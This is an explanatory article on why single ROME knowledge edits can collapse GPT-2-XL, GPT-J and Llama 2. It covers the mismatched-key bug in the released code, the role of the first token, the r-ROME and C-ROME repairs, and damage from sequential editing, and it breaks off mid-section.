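# How a single model edit can collapse a language model

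## What happens when one edited fact breaks a language model?

Model editing, also known as knowledge editing, changes a trained language model's output about a chosen fact by directly altering some of the model's weights. It should leave the model's other behavior unchanged. After an edit about who owns a company, for example, the model should still write stories and answer other questions as before. In early 2024, researchers found that some single edits can destroy nearly all of a model's abilities. In *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) used a popular editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), to insert the fact that Elon Musk had acquired Twitter into GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. When prompted for a story, the original GPT-J generated one about Lily, who met a unicorn. The edited model returned a word fragment, a scrap of web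 markup and a long run of opening square brackets.

The model's test scores fell along with the quality of its prose. On PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physics, accuracy dropped from 75% to 55% (guessing would give 50%). On HellaSwag, where the model must choose the right ending from four, it fell from 50% to 26%, one point above chance. On LAMBADA, where the model must supply the last word of a passage, it fell from 61% to zero. Researchers call this loss of general ability after an edit "collapse". It is different from the "model collapse" that comes from training on AI-generated text.

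### How ROME edits a fact

Language models pick up errors in training and go out of date as the world changes. Retraining them is expensive, and editing is meant to be a cheaper fix. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) introduced the editing method ROME and described a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (Space Needle, is located in, Seattle). An edit keeps the subject and relation but changes the object, for example from Seattle to Paris, so that the model places the Space Needle in Paris.

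Making the swap requires some idea of where the model stores the fact. A language model of this kind splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes a vector for each token through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. The feed-forward network multiplies its input by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Meng and colleagues treat that second matrix as a key-value store, in which the input vector is the key that represents the subject and the output vector is the value that carries what the model has learned about it.

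ROME then works in four steps.

1. Find the layer. The researchers ran the model on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", added noise to the subject so that the model lost the answer, and restored its internal states one at a time to see which of them brought "Seattle" back. Over 1,000 facts, the states that mattered sat mostly in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject. ROME does not repeat this search for every fact. It always edits the 18th of 48 layers in GPT-2-XL and the 6th of 28 in GPT-J.
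2. Compute the key. The model reads the subject's name after each of some 50 short random texts, and ROME averages the vectors that reach the second matrix.
3. Compute the value. An optimizer searches for an output vector that makes the model finish the prompt with the new object, and pays a penalty for changing how the model continues "Space Needle is a".
4. Write the pair into the weights. ROME adds a rank-one matrix, the product of one column vector and one row vector, to the second matrix. The chosen key now returns the new value, and the mathematics aims to disturb the other stored pairs as little as possible.

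The edit changes only one matrix in the model. Meng and colleagues built the method to study how models store knowledge, and they warned that it edits one fact at a time and was not meant as a practical tool for large-scale training. Others adopted it as an editing tool anyway.

The same paper introduced COUNTERFACT, a dataset of 21,919 deliberately false statements for testing such methods. Before editing, the model assigns each new object a lower probability than the true one, so a successful edit can't reflect a preference the model already had.

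### How the collapse came to light

Researchers were worried about the side effects of editing before they discovered that a single edit could collapse a model. In October 2023, Li, Zhang and colleagues asked in *Unveiling the Pitfalls of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* whether editing might set off a "butterfly effect". The damage they found was limited to facts close to the edit, and the model as a whole still worked. For example, if one edit changes Marie's husband from Pierre to Jacques, and a second changes Jacques's wife from Marie to Maurice, the model may still answer "Marie" when asked whose husband Jacques is. They also found that editing a fact and then editing it back could leave the model worse at recalling correct answers it could give before.

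*Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (Gupta, Rao and Anumanchipalli, January 2024) reports the larger failure, found while studying how many edits one model can take. The researchers drew four random sets of 1,000 facts from COUNTERFACT and wrote them one after another into GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J. They tested the models on four standard language tasks about every ten edits. With ROME, the models' abilities declined slowly at first, then vanished after a single edit. Past that point, GPT-J completed a sentence about the language people use in Kentucky by repeating the word "Finnish".

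A single ROME edit can break a language model that has never been edited before. Gupta and colleagues showed this by taking the edits at which models had failed and making each of them first, on a fresh copy. The fresh copy failed too, so the cause was the particular edit and not accumulated damage from the hundreds before it. The edited layer had moved about 400 times as far from its original weights as it did after an ordinary edit. They named these disabling edits, although ROME had successfully inserted the new fact each time. They ran the same test on MEMIT, a successor to ROME that spreads each change over several layers, and found that an edit that broke the model at the end of a long sequence did not break a fresh copy.

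Two more groups reported the problem in February. Yang and colleagues did so in a paper that later appeared in the Findings of the ACL, a computational linguistics conference. In *WilKE*, Hu, Cao and colleagues (2024) made 1,024 edits in a row on the same two GPT models and tracked the size of the weights in the edited layer. The weights grew in steps, jumping suddenly at certain facts. Changing the order of the edits did not remove the jumps, and the same facts produced them when edited alone. Most of these facts caused jumps in both models. Hu and colleagues named the jumps "toxicity flash" and described them as new, as Yang and colleagues did with collapse. In March, Gupta, Baskaran and Anumanchipalli (2024) wrote in *Rebuilding ROME* that the January paper came first and that the other two groups had found the effect independently. Three independent reports within about two months make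 a bug in one laboratory's setup an unlikely explanation, although all three groups tested the same method on largely the same models and data.

### A search through every edit

After Gupta's group discovered disabling edits by accident, Yang and colleagues set out to find all of them. This meant testing tens of thousands of edited models, far too many to run through full benchmarks, so they used perplexity as a quick measure of whether a model still worked.

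Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text, so higher is worse. It is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 and 1/8 to the four tokens of a text. The negative natural logarithms are 0.69, 1.39, 1.39 and 2.08. They average 1.39, and e raised to that power is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. The unedited GPT-J scores about 50 on the 50 English sentences that Yang and colleagues used for the search, which came from sources such as Wikipedia, news and web text.

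In an initial test of ROME on GPT-J, a small number of edits produced models with extremely high perplexity. The 30 models with the highest perplexity averaged 53% on PIQA, 26% on HellaSwag and almost exactly zero on LAMBADA.

The full experiment then tested every combination of four editing methods, three models and two datasets. The methods were ROME, MEMIT, fine-tuning with a cap on how far any weight may move, and MEND, in which a small auxiliary network predicts the weight change. The models were GPT-2-XL, GPT-J and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. The datasets were COUNTERFACT and the 10,000-item test set of ZsRE, a collection of question-and-answer facts. Every edit started from the original model, so damage from one edit could not carry over to another. Yang and colleagues counted a model as collapsed when its perplexity passed 1,000. The runs took about 43 days on one A100 graphics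 processor.

Editing with ROME on COUNTERFACT collapsed all three models. Out of 21,919 edits to each model, 77 collapsed GPT-2-XL (about 0.35%), 85 collapsed GPT-J (about 0.39%) and 21 collapsed Llama 2 (about 0.1%).

Using a perplexity of 1,000 as the dividing line probably has little effect on these counts, because ordinary edits stay far below it. In a follow-up, *Understanding the Collapse of LLMs in Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2024) made 1,000 randomly chosen COUNTERFACT edits from outside the harmful set. The highest perplexity any of these edits produced was 74 on GPT-2-XL, 51 on GPT-J and 37 on Llama 2.

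For each model, the researchers ran the single worst edit through the three benchmarks:

| Model | State | PIQA | HellaSwag | LAMBADA | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | | 0.500 | 0.250 | 0.000 | |
| GPT-2-XL | original | 0.708 | 0.400 | 0.446 | 68 |
| GPT-2-XL | edited | 0.527 | 0.257 | 0.000 | 179,838 |
| GPT-J | original | 0.754 | 0.495 | 0.614 | 50 |
| GPT-J | edited | 0.519 | 0.262 | 0.000 | 184,391 |
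| Llama 2 | original | 0.785 | 0.571 | 0.681 | 37 |
| Llama 2 | edited | 0.509 | 0.261 | 0.001 | 7,751 |

Both edited GPT models predict text worse than uniform guessing would. They have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, so a model that gave every token the same probability would have a perplexity of about 50,000. The edited GPT-J has a perplexity of 184,391, which means it gives too much probability to the wrong tokens. The edited Llama 2 has a much lower perplexity, but its benchmark scores are just as close to guessing.

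ROME edits to GPT-J from the ZsRE dataset caused no anomalies, and perplexity stayed between about 48.8 and 49.4. For the other combinations of the four main methods, Yang and colleagues plot the perplexities without giving counts, and they mention no other collapse from a single edit in the text. They also tested a fifth method, Knowledge Neurons, which modifies individual neurons linked to a fact. They tried it on only the first 1,000 COUNTERFACT edits, and it frequently collapsed all three models. Knowledge Neurons was already known to edit poorly. In tests by Meng and colleagues on GPT-2-XL, it made the new fact more likely than the old one only 29% of the time. ROME's collapses drew more attention because ROME was otherwise among the best methods available.

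### Which edits do the damage

Yang and colleagues collected the 107 COUNTERFACT edits that had collapsed at least one of the three models and named the set HardCF. These harmless-looking edits include completing "France is a part of the" with "FIFA" or "Scotland's capital city is" with "Beijing", either of which collapses GPT-2-XL. GPT-J collapses when "Xbox is a product of" is completed with "Dodge" or "Spain is located in" with "Antarctica". In the edits that collapse the two GPT models, the subject is nearly always a single common word at the start of the prompt.

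Llama 2 is instead harmed by 21 edits about names that end in a period, such as "Call Cobbs, Jr." or "Bandai Co., Ltd." In their follow-up, Yang and colleagues found that these edits do no comparable harm to GPT-2-XL, GPT-J, Mistral-7B or Llama 3 8B. The other 86 edits in HardCF must therefore collapse GPT-2-XL, GPT-J or both. Since GPT-2-XL accounts for 77 collapses and GPT-J for 85, 76 edits must collapse both. Nearly every edit that breaks GPT-2-XL, the smaller model, thus also breaks GPT-J, though different organizations trained them. This suggests that the cause is the form of the edit rather than what one model happened to know.

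The follow-up also refined the description of the GPT cases. Collapse depends on the subject being a single token in first position, with only a few exceptions on GPT-J, such as the doubled name "Jackson Jackson". Llama 2, Mistral and Llama 3 avoid this kind of collapse because their tokenizers put a special start marker before every input, which moves the subject to second position. When the researchers removed the marker, these models collapsed too. The researchers did not explain the period cases, choosing not to pursue such a rare pattern.

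The position of the subject may also explain the lack of collapses on ZsRE, which phrases facts as questions such as "Who was the architect of Villa Kampen?", where the subject seldom comes first.

A pattern found in 107 cases could be a coincidence, so it helps that Yang and colleagues also used it to predict new ones. They had GPT-3.5 write false statements about well-known one-word subjects placed at the start of the prompt, and kept 1,392 after removing duplicates. ROME collapsed GPT-2-XL on 469 of them, or about 34%, nearly a hundred times the rate in COUNTERFACT. Most of the edits did not cause collapse, perhaps because tokenizers split many single words into several tokens.

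These subjects are countries, companies and famous products, whose facts someone might want to update. The overall rate of one in 285 can therefore understate the risk to a user whose edits begin with "Canada" or "Twitter".

Later work has confirmed the pattern on a small scale. *Resolving UnderEdit & OverEdit with Iterative & Neighbor-Assisted Model Editing* (2025) mentions in passing that ROME is known to collapse. In July 2026, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, in *KnowledgeDebugger*, tested three facts that earlier studies had not used, again on GPT-2-XL. An edit that placed China in Antarctica, with "China" as the first word, raised perplexity 50-fold. The other two edits did no harm. One was about Sri Lanka, whose name takes more than one token, and the other made Paris the capital of Germany, with "Germany" in mid-sentence. Three edits on a model from 2019 are more a demonstration than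 a study. But Benz and colleagues ran ROME through EasyEdit, the public library Yang's group had used, so anyone using the standard tool could still run into the failure.

### Why earlier tests missed them

ROME had been public for nearly two years, and tested on thousands of edits, before anyone reported a collapse. The rarity of harmful edits explains much of the delay. Meng and colleagues reported averages over 7,500 COUNTERFACT edits to GPT-2-XL. At a rate of 0.35%, about 26 of those edits should have ruined the model. Even if all 26 had scored zero on the test of neighboring facts, which checks whether an edit about one subject spills over to similar ones, the 75.4% average would have dropped by about a quarter of a point, less than its stated margin of error of 0.7. Gupta and colleagues found direct evidence of averages hiding such edits. Among 5,000 separate ROME edits to GPT-J, they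 found a distinct cluster with abnormally large weight changes, yet over the full set the new fact was more probable than the old one 99.9% of the time.

Looking at edits one by one would not have been enough either. Most of the usual scores check only whether one particular word has become more likely than another, so a model that can no longer write a sentence may still pass. Hu and colleagues remarked that the edits behind their sudden jumps scored fairly well on standard single-edit tests. Yang and colleagues found a similar problem with locality, the share of unrelated test questions whose answers an edit leaves unchanged. In GPT-2-XL, an edit that made Microsoft the manufacturer of Motion, an Apple product, raised perplexity to 6,275 and lowered PIQA accuracy to 55%, yet its locality score was perfect. Another edit, which moved Vanderbilt University to Toronto, scored zero for locality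 but left the model working well, with a perplexity of 68.

One hint had come from human readers. Meng and colleagues asked 15 volunteers to compare texts from models edited with ROME and with constrained fine-tuning, over 50 inserted facts. The volunteers tended to find ROME's text less fluent, a loss that did not show up in the automatic scores. This was probably a milder problem than collapse, because if the 50 facts were drawn at random from COUNTERFACT, there was only about a one in six chance that they included any edit that causes collapse.

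## Why does one edit do so much damage, and can it be prevented?

The collapse comes from a mismatch between ROME's published equations and its released code. In *Rebuilding ROME*, Gupta and colleagues report that they could not find a reason in the equations why some updates were so large. They then found that the code used two different versions of the key in one formula. Yang and colleagues found the same fault independently.

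### The intended update

An edit replaces the layer's second matrix, W, with W + Δ. The intended update matrix is

Δ = (v − W k̄)(C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ k̄)

- k̄ is the prefixed key, the one averaged over the random texts.
- v is the new value.
- W k̄ is what the layer returned for that key before the edit. The difference v − W k̄, called the residual, is therefore the correction the layer needs.
- C is a fixed matrix that summarizes the keys found in ordinary text. If those keys are the columns of a matrix K, then C = KKᵀ. C⁻¹ is its inverse.
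- The superscript ᵀ turns a column of numbers into a row.

The numerator is a rank-one matrix, and the denominator is a single number. To see what the edit does to the rest of the model, apply Δ to any key x:

Δx = (v − W k̄) × (k̄ᵀC⁻¹x) / (k̄ᵀC⁻¹k̄)

The edit adds the same residual to the layer's output for every key x, scaled by a multiplier that depends on how much x overlaps with k̄. The multiplier is 1 when x equals k̄, so the layer returns exactly v, and 0 when x has no overlap with k̄, so the output doesn't change. C⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which ordinary keys have large components, which helps protect other facts. The multiplier's denominator is the squared length of k̄ measured with C⁻¹, so it is always positive and is small only if k̄ is small.

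### The update in the released code

According to Gupta and colleagues, the code computes this instead:

Δ = (v − W k_u)(C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k̄)ᵀ k_u)

Here k_u is the unprefixed key, which comes from the prompt alone. It has taken the place of k̄ in the residual and in the denominator, while the row vector in the numerator still uses k̄. A key x now receives

Δx = (v − W k_u) × (k̄ᵀC⁻¹x) / (k̄ᵀC⁻¹k_u)

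When x is k_u, the multiplier is 1 and the layer returns exactly v. The test prompt produces k_u, so the edit passes the test. But the denominator now measures the overlap between two different vectors instead of a squared length, and it is close to zero if those vectors are nearly at right angles. The layer then adds an enormous multiple of the residual to its output for other keys.

A small example shows the size of the effect. Let C be the identity matrix, which drops out of the formula, and let k̄ = (1, 0) and k_u = (0.01, 1). The overlap between the two keys is 0.01, so the multiplier for k̄ is 1/0.01, or 100. The table compares the released code with two consistent versions of the formula, one using k̄ throughout and the other k_u.

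| Key receiving the residual | Released code | k̄ everywhere | k_u everywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| k̄ = (1, 0) | 100 | 1 | 0.01 |
| k_u = (0.01, 1) | 1 | 0.01 | 1 |
| Some other key, (0.3, 0.2) | 30 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

A change to one matrix can ruin a model with dozens of layers because every token passes through that matrix. The model adds the edited layer's output to a running vector that all later layers take as input, so a correction 30 or 100 times too large can overwhelm everything else in that vector.

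Measurements on real edits match the algebra. Yang and colleagues compared the edits that cause collapse with 1,000 ordinary ones. In GPT-2-XL, the denominator averaged 0.04 for the harmful edits and 9.60 for the ordinary ones, while the numerators averaged 169 and 80. GPT-J gave similar figures, with denominators of 0.04 and 12.78. In Llama 2, the denominators were 0.01 and 2.63, and the numerator was smaller in the harmful edits. The tiny denominator therefore causes nearly all the damage. Dividing the GPT-2-XL averages suggests that a harmful update is about 500 times as large as an ordinary one. This estimate is crude, but it is close to the 400-fold difference reported in January 2024.

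### Why only some facts trigger the fault

The code uses mismatched keys in every edit, but more than 99% of edits do no such harm because the two keys, k̄ and k_u, are similar in most prompts. They differ sharply when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt.

Attention in GPT-style models brings in information only from earlier tokens, so the first token can draw only on itself. If the prompt begins with "France", the model computes k_u at the first position, but the random texts used for k̄ put "France" at a later one. ROME takes the key at the subject's last token, which is never first for "Sri Lanka", so that subject is safe even at the start of a prompt. In the harmful edit about China, Benz and colleagues found that the denominator and the size of the update each differed from their usual values of around 10 by a factor of about a thousand.

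To test this explanation, Yang and colleagues plotted the keys in two dimensions and found that the first tokens of ordinary GPT-2-XL prompts were as unusual as the keys in the harmful edits. When they put random text in front of the harmful prompts, the keys moved close to the normal ones. The keys are therefore unusual because of their position, not because of the facts or the editing. First-token keys also lie very close together. At the edited layer of GPT-2-XL, their average distance from their common center was 0.58, compared with 13.9 for later tokens.

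The researchers then tested whether the position embedding was responsible. In GPT-2-XL, this is a learned vector added to each token to mark its place in the text. When they gave the first token the second token's position embedding and repeated the harmful edits, average perplexity in GPT-2-XL fell from 19,878 to 1,398, though the model was still broken. In GPT-J, it fell only from 28,835 to 26,978. Giving a subject in second position the first position's embedding raised average perplexity in GPT-2-XL from 69 to 39,715 but left GPT-J unharmed. The position embedding is thus a large part of the cause in GPT-2-XL but a negligible part in GPT-J. GPT-J encodes position differently, inside the attention step, where a token that can attend only to itself is unaffected by a change in its position number.

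In the encoder of T5-3B, where tokens can attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones, the first tokens looked like any others. This supports the idea that having no earlier context makes the first token unusual in GPT-2-XL, although the two models differ in many other ways.

The start marker that protects Llama 2, Mistral-7B and Llama 3 fits the same explanation. Without the marker, Llama 2's perplexity averaged about 67,000 after the edits that harm the GPT models.

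### What is special about the first token

Work outside model editing has since explained more about the first position. Language models commonly direct a large share of their attention there, whatever the word, a pattern called an attention sink. In *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) report that the start marker receives almost 80% of the attention in a typical prompt in Llama 3.1 405B. They argue that this usefully limits how much attention mixes information between tokens, since too much mixing over many layers makes the tokens' vectors hard to tell apart. Attending to a token with little content lets part of the model have almost no effect when no change is needed. When they changed a single word in a text given to Gemma 7B, the effect spread much further between tokens if they had removed the start marker.

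The first token's vector also has a few extremely large entries, known as massive activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) found that these entries stay almost the same whatever the input. Setting just four of them to zero in Llama 2 7B cut its average accuracy on five benchmarks from 69% to 37%, while fixing them at their average values did no harm. They act as constants that the model needs, and they hold little information about the word itself.

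Two papers from 2026 trace how this happens in newer models. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Llama and Qwen models, one or two early blocks add the extreme values, and the next normalization step turns the affected tokens into nearly constant vectors. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies Qwen3-4B, which adds no start marker. In that model, the first word of the user's text takes on the special role, and from the seventh layer on, its vector is nearly the same for very different inputs.

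*A Mechanistic Account of Attention Sinks in GPT-2* (Ran-Milo, Ofek and Mendel, 2026), which studies the smallest GPT-2, helps explain the embedding swaps. When the researchers replaced the first position's embedding with the second's, attention to the first token fell to 3% of its usual level. Erasing the word's own embedding had almost no effect. They also point out that models without position embeddings still develop attention sinks, so those models must produce them in another way. This agrees with the contrast between GPT-2-XL and GPT-J.

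These studies examined unedited models, so applying them to ROME is an inference. It is a reasonable one, since they describe the same oddity that Yang's group found in the keys, but the results for Llama models differ. Yang's group saw first-token keys bunch together in GPT-J and GPT-2-XL, but not in Llama 2, Mistral-7B or Llama 3. The later papers report near-constant vectors in Llama models too, possibly because they measured the vectors that enter each block rather than the keys inside the feed-forward network.

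*One Mask to Rule Them All* (Holmov, Youssef and colleagues, 2026) found that successful ROME edits write an unusually strong signal into the model, which makes later layers attend too much to the edited subject. The old fact remains in the model but no longer reaches the output. This explanation applies to ordinary edits and does not depend on the subject coming first.

### Llama 2 and names that end in a period

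The 21 edits that collapse Llama 2 even with its start marker show the same mismatch between k̄ and k_u, and using k̄ throughout prevents the collapse. It is still unclear why a name such as "Call Cobbs, Jr." produces such an unusual k_u.

Massive activations may explain this. Sun, Chen and colleagues found them in Llama 2 7B at the first token and at the first period or line break. GPT-2 has them only at the first token. *House of Cards* (2024) adds that when a start marker is present, the first word loses its extreme values but the first period keeps them. The last token of the subject "Call Cobbs, Jr." can be the first period in the prompt. The sample prefixes that Gupta and colleagues list all end in a period, so once a prefix is added, the subject's period is no longer the first. The two keys would then differ for much the same reason as they do for "France" in GPT-2-XL.

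No one has tested this directly, and Mistral-7B complicates it because that model also has massive activations at periods, yet the 21 edits don't harm it. Its later periods may have massive activations too, in which case k̄ and k_u would still match.

### Does the repair work?

The repair is to use one key throughout. Gupta's group released r-ROME, which uses k̄ everywhere as the published equation requires, and p-ROME, which uses k_u everywhere. Yang's group made the same change as r-ROME, named it C-ROME, for "consistent", and showed that it prevents collapse. Benz and colleagues confirmed that r-ROME returns every measurement to normal for their China edit.

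Preventing collapse did not make the edits succeed, however. Yang and colleagues tested C-ROME on the edits that had collapsed each model:

| | GPT-2-XL | GPT-J | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst perplexity with ROME | 26,085 | 25,909 | 10,575 |
| Worst perplexity with C-ROME | 71 | 52 | 33 |
| New fact takes hold | 5% | 31% | 19% |
| New fact takes hold, with a prefix at test time | 100% | 100% | 91% |
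| Rephrased prompts answered with the new fact, with a prefix | 17% | 33% | 29% |

(Another table in the same paper puts GPT-2-XL's worst perplexity under ROME near 180,000, as the group's earlier study did. The model is unusable at either figure.)

C-ROME prevents the collapse, but it inserted the new fact in only 4 of the 77 edits that had collapsed GPT-2-XL. In the toy example, using k̄ throughout the update means that the unprefixed prompt, whose key is k_u, receives only 1% of the correction, so the model still gives its old answer. The released code did insert the fact for that prompt, but the same update damaged the rest of the model.

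Yang's group therefore added a random prefix from those used in editing when they tested the model. The prefix moves the subject to a later position, where its key resembles k̄, and the model gives the new fact. This workaround depends on some text coming before the subject. Chat systems usually place instructions before a user's question, so a subject would seldom come first, but a plain text model given a prompt that begins with "France" would still give the old answer.

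Even with the prefix, the edited models gave the new fact for only 17% to 33% of rephrased prompts. Part of this weakness is common to all ROME edits, since the rate for ordinary edits was only 42% to 50%. A possible reason is that rephrasing a prompt changes the subject's key. *On the Limitations of Rank-One Model Editing in Answering Multi-hop Questions* (2026) connects ROME's weaker results on rephrased prompts in GPT-J to differences between the original and rephrased prompts' keys, especially when the edit is in a higher layer. The formula predicts weaker results when the keys differ, because a key that overlaps less with k̄ receives less of the correction.

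p-ROME has the opposite trade-off. It should insert the fact for the unprefixed prompt, but in the toy example k̄ receives only 1% of the correction. Gupta's averages show a milder form of this on GPT-2-XL, where p-ROME made the new answer more likely than the old one on 89% of rephrased prompts, compared with 96% for r-ROME. There may be a further problem with subjects in first position. Since first-token keys are so close together in GPT-2-XL, an edit written at one of them could also affect texts that begin with other words. Gupta's group reports averages over all subjects, which would not reveal this.

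### Why the average success rate looks so good

C-ROME's failures are compatible with r-ROME's reported success rate of 99.74%. Gupta and colleagues averaged that rate over 5,000 separate edits to GPT-J. At the collapse rate found in the full search, only about 19 of these would have been collapse cases. The reported rate allows for 13 failures, so r-ROME could have failed on most of those 19 edits and still reached it.

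The score is also lenient, because the new answer only has to be more probable than the old one. Still, the results show that the repair does little harm to ordinary edits. On GPT-J, the score for leaving neighboring facts unchanged rose from 75.8% to 80.6%, and the score on rephrased prompts rose from 96.3% to 99.1%. On GPT-2-XL, the combined score was nearly the same, at 89.2 compared with 89.4 for the original code.

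### Results on newer models

Tests on newer open-weight models are encouraging but mostly report averages. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) tested r-ROME on Gemma 3 12B, using the best single layer for each dataset. r-ROME reached 100% accuracy on COUNTERFACT, so it had none of the failures that C-ROME had on older models. However, that score covers only the edited prompts, not the model's general abilities. On WikiBio, another editing dataset, accuracy was 85%.

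*An Information-Theoretic Framework for Robust Large Language Model Editing* (2025) reports that ROME inserted 98.8% of COUNTERFACT facts into Qwen3 1.7B, with 39.4% success on rephrased prompts and 98.8% locality. Qwen3 is worth examining further because, at least in the 4B version, no start marker protects the first word. Whether the original code would collapse Qwen3 may depend on which layer is edited, since Shi's group found that the first token becomes nearly constant only from the seventh layer.

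Holmov and colleagues checked this more directly by measuring perplexity after single ROME edits. On average, perplexity rose from 9.46 to 9.59 in Llama 3.2 3B and from 7.43 to 8.07 in Qwen2.5 7B. In GPT-2-XL it rose from 17.8 to 44.5, and one edit raised it to 21.8 million.

The same group also rescued collapsed models by training a mask that sets about 10% of the edited matrix's weights to zero. They trained it on 3,000 different edits so that one mask would work for many facts. In GPT-2-XL, it lowered perplexity from 21.8 million to 55. In four other badly damaged models, it lowered perplexity from between 748 and 1,196 to between 32 and 35. The mask usually removes the new fact as well, and it reversed 82% of the edits that were not used in training. Anyone who still has the original weights can do better by restoring the one matrix that ROME changed.

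## What happens as edits accumulate?

Keeping a model up to date by editing it means making many edits to the same copy, each on top of the last, which researchers call sequential editing. One bad edit can break the model at once, as happens with ROME's mismatched keys, or a long run of ordinary edits can gradually degrade it. A collapsed model looks much the same in either case, so researchers have to test it during the sequence to tell which happened.

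### Slow forgetting, then a sudden break

Gupta and colleagues designed their January 2024 study to follow this process. They used four samples of 1,000 COUNTERFACT facts, with no subject repeated within a sample, so no edit was meant to replace an earlier one. As they edited GPT-2-XL and GPT-J, they checked how many earlier edits still worked. They also tested the models on four standard tasks from GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests. The tasks were to judge whether a film review was positive, whether two sentences meant the same thing, whether one sentence followed from another, and whether a sentence was grammatical.

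The researchers call the slow decline under ROME gradual forgetting. Nearly every new edit still succeeded, but the models lost earlier edits, did worse on neighboring facts and scored lower on the four tasks. The sudden break that followed, which they call catastrophic forgetting, came after 100 to 1,000 edits, depending on the run.

That timing roughly matches the single-edit results. About one COUNTERFACT edit in 258 collapses a fresh GPT-J, so a random sequence should reach its first disabling edit after about 260 edits on average, and has a 98% chance of reaching one within 1,000. The layer also moves about 400 times as far on average after a disabling edit (3.3 × 10⁻⁴) as after a normal one (8.2 × 10⁻⁷), or three orders of magnitude according to the paper. This gap also suggests that single edits are the cause.

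The gradual phase needs a different explanation. ROME changes the same layer with every edit and leaves the others unchanged. Gupta and colleagues found that the edited layer's weights drifted steadily from their original values, and they argue that the layer gradually becomes less compatible with those around it. This is plausible, but their evidence shows only that drift and forgetting increased together, not that the drift caused the forgetting.

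MEMIT lasted longer than ROME. The researchers made 2,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, one at a time, and the model broke after about 1,400. The edit that triggered the collapse did not break a fresh copy of the model, so the collapse was cumulative. It was also narrower than ROME's, because GPT-J suddenly forgot many of its edited facts but its scores on the four tasks held up. GPT-2-XL did worse on the tasks as MEMIT edits accumulated, and it lost the ability to recognize paraphrases long before it broke.

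### Hard edits and ordinary edits

Yang and colleagues compared HardCF, the 107 harmful edits from their single-edit search, with 107 edits chosen at random from the rest of COUNTERFACT. They applied each set in sequence with four methods on three models and measured perplexity after every edit, using 1,000 sentences instead of the earlier 50.

On the hard edits, nearly every combination of method and model collapsed within 60 edits. On the ordinary ones, ROME and MEMIT kept perplexity stable, while constrained fine-tuning and MEND failed just as they had on the hard set. The results for Llama 2 show the pattern:

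| Method | Edits | Perplexity | PIQA | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 37 | 0.785 | 0.681 |
| ROME | ordinary | 38 | 0.780 | 0.673 |
| ROME | hard | 119 billion | 0.540 | 0.000 |
| MEMIT | ordinary | 100 | 0.707 | 0.492 |
| MEMIT | hard | 68,500 | 0.526 | 0.000 |
| Fine-tuning | ordinary | 2,170 | 0.576 | 0.000 |
| Fine-tuning | hard | 2,120 | 0.589 | 0.000 |
| MEND | ordinary | 44,600 | 0.516 | 0.000 |
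| MEND | hard | 40,700 | 0.529 | 0.000 |

ROME did almost no damage over 107 ordinary edits. After MEMIT's edits, Llama 2 could barely answer factual questions, so the damage was greater than its perplexity suggests.

Two combinations of method and model avoided collapse on the hard edits, but neither was a success. MEMIT left GPT-2-XL with a healthy perplexity of 73, largely because only 23 of the 107 edits succeeded. Fine-tuning kept GPT-J below the collapse threshold of 1,000 but still damaged it seriously, raising its perplexity from 50 to 269.

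The hard sequence adds little to the single-edit results for ROME, because most of the edits in it collapse the two GPT models individually. The MEMIT result is more informative, because Yang's group mentions no single MEMIT edit that collapses a model, yet fewer than 60 hard edits collapsed GPT-J and Llama 2, while 107 ordinary edits did not. Cumulative damage therefore depends on which facts are edited as well as how many.

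The group made a dataset called HardEdit to give other researchers a larger test. It draws on the false statements that GPT-3.5 had written. GPT-3.5 first listed about 400 subjects, then wrote statements about ten of them at a time, using examples from HardCF as a guide. HardEdit keeps only the 469 statements that collapsed GPT-2-XL when the group used ROME to edit them in.

Sequential editing on HardEdit damaged nearly every model. Fine-tuning now collapsed GPT-J too, raising its perplexity to 2,109. MEMIT on GPT-2-XL was again the exception, with perplexity peaking at 545, but only about 1.3% of its edits succeeded. HardEdit is a stress test built from edits the researchers selected for causing failures, so it can't show how often ordinary users would damage a model.

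### How far the repair goes

If mismatched keys cause the sudden break, repairing them should leave only the slow damage. Gupta and colleagues tested this by making 5,000 edits in a row to GPT-J with each of their repaired versions. The scores below are percentages, and the overall score is the harmonic mean of the other three.

| Score after 5,000 sequential edits | Original code | r-ROME | p-ROME |
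|---|---|---|---|
| New fact more probable than old | 62.4 | 97.9 | 99.9 |
| Same, on rephrased prompts | 59.1 | 96.2 | 94.1 |
| Neighboring facts unchanged | 52.1 | 59.5 | 52.6 |
| Overall | 57.5 | 80.2 | 75.6 |

Each test compares the probabilities of two answers, so a model with no knowledge would score about 50. The original code left GPT-J close to that level. r-ROME avoided the sudden collapse and kept almost all of its edits, but it did not protect neighboring facts. Its score on those facts was 80.6 when each edit started from a fresh model and 59.5 after 5,000 edits in sequence.

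The paper's main text describes this as large-scale editing "without loss of performance", but its limitations section is more accurate. The researchers acknowledge there that performance on other tasks still declines and that the updates keep growing, and they call this an inherent limitation of ROME.

### Damage to the strongest directions in the weights

Work from 2026 tries to explain the slow damage. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, look at what repeated edits do to the structure of the weight matrix. They use singular value decomposition, which splits a matrix into separate channels:

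W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

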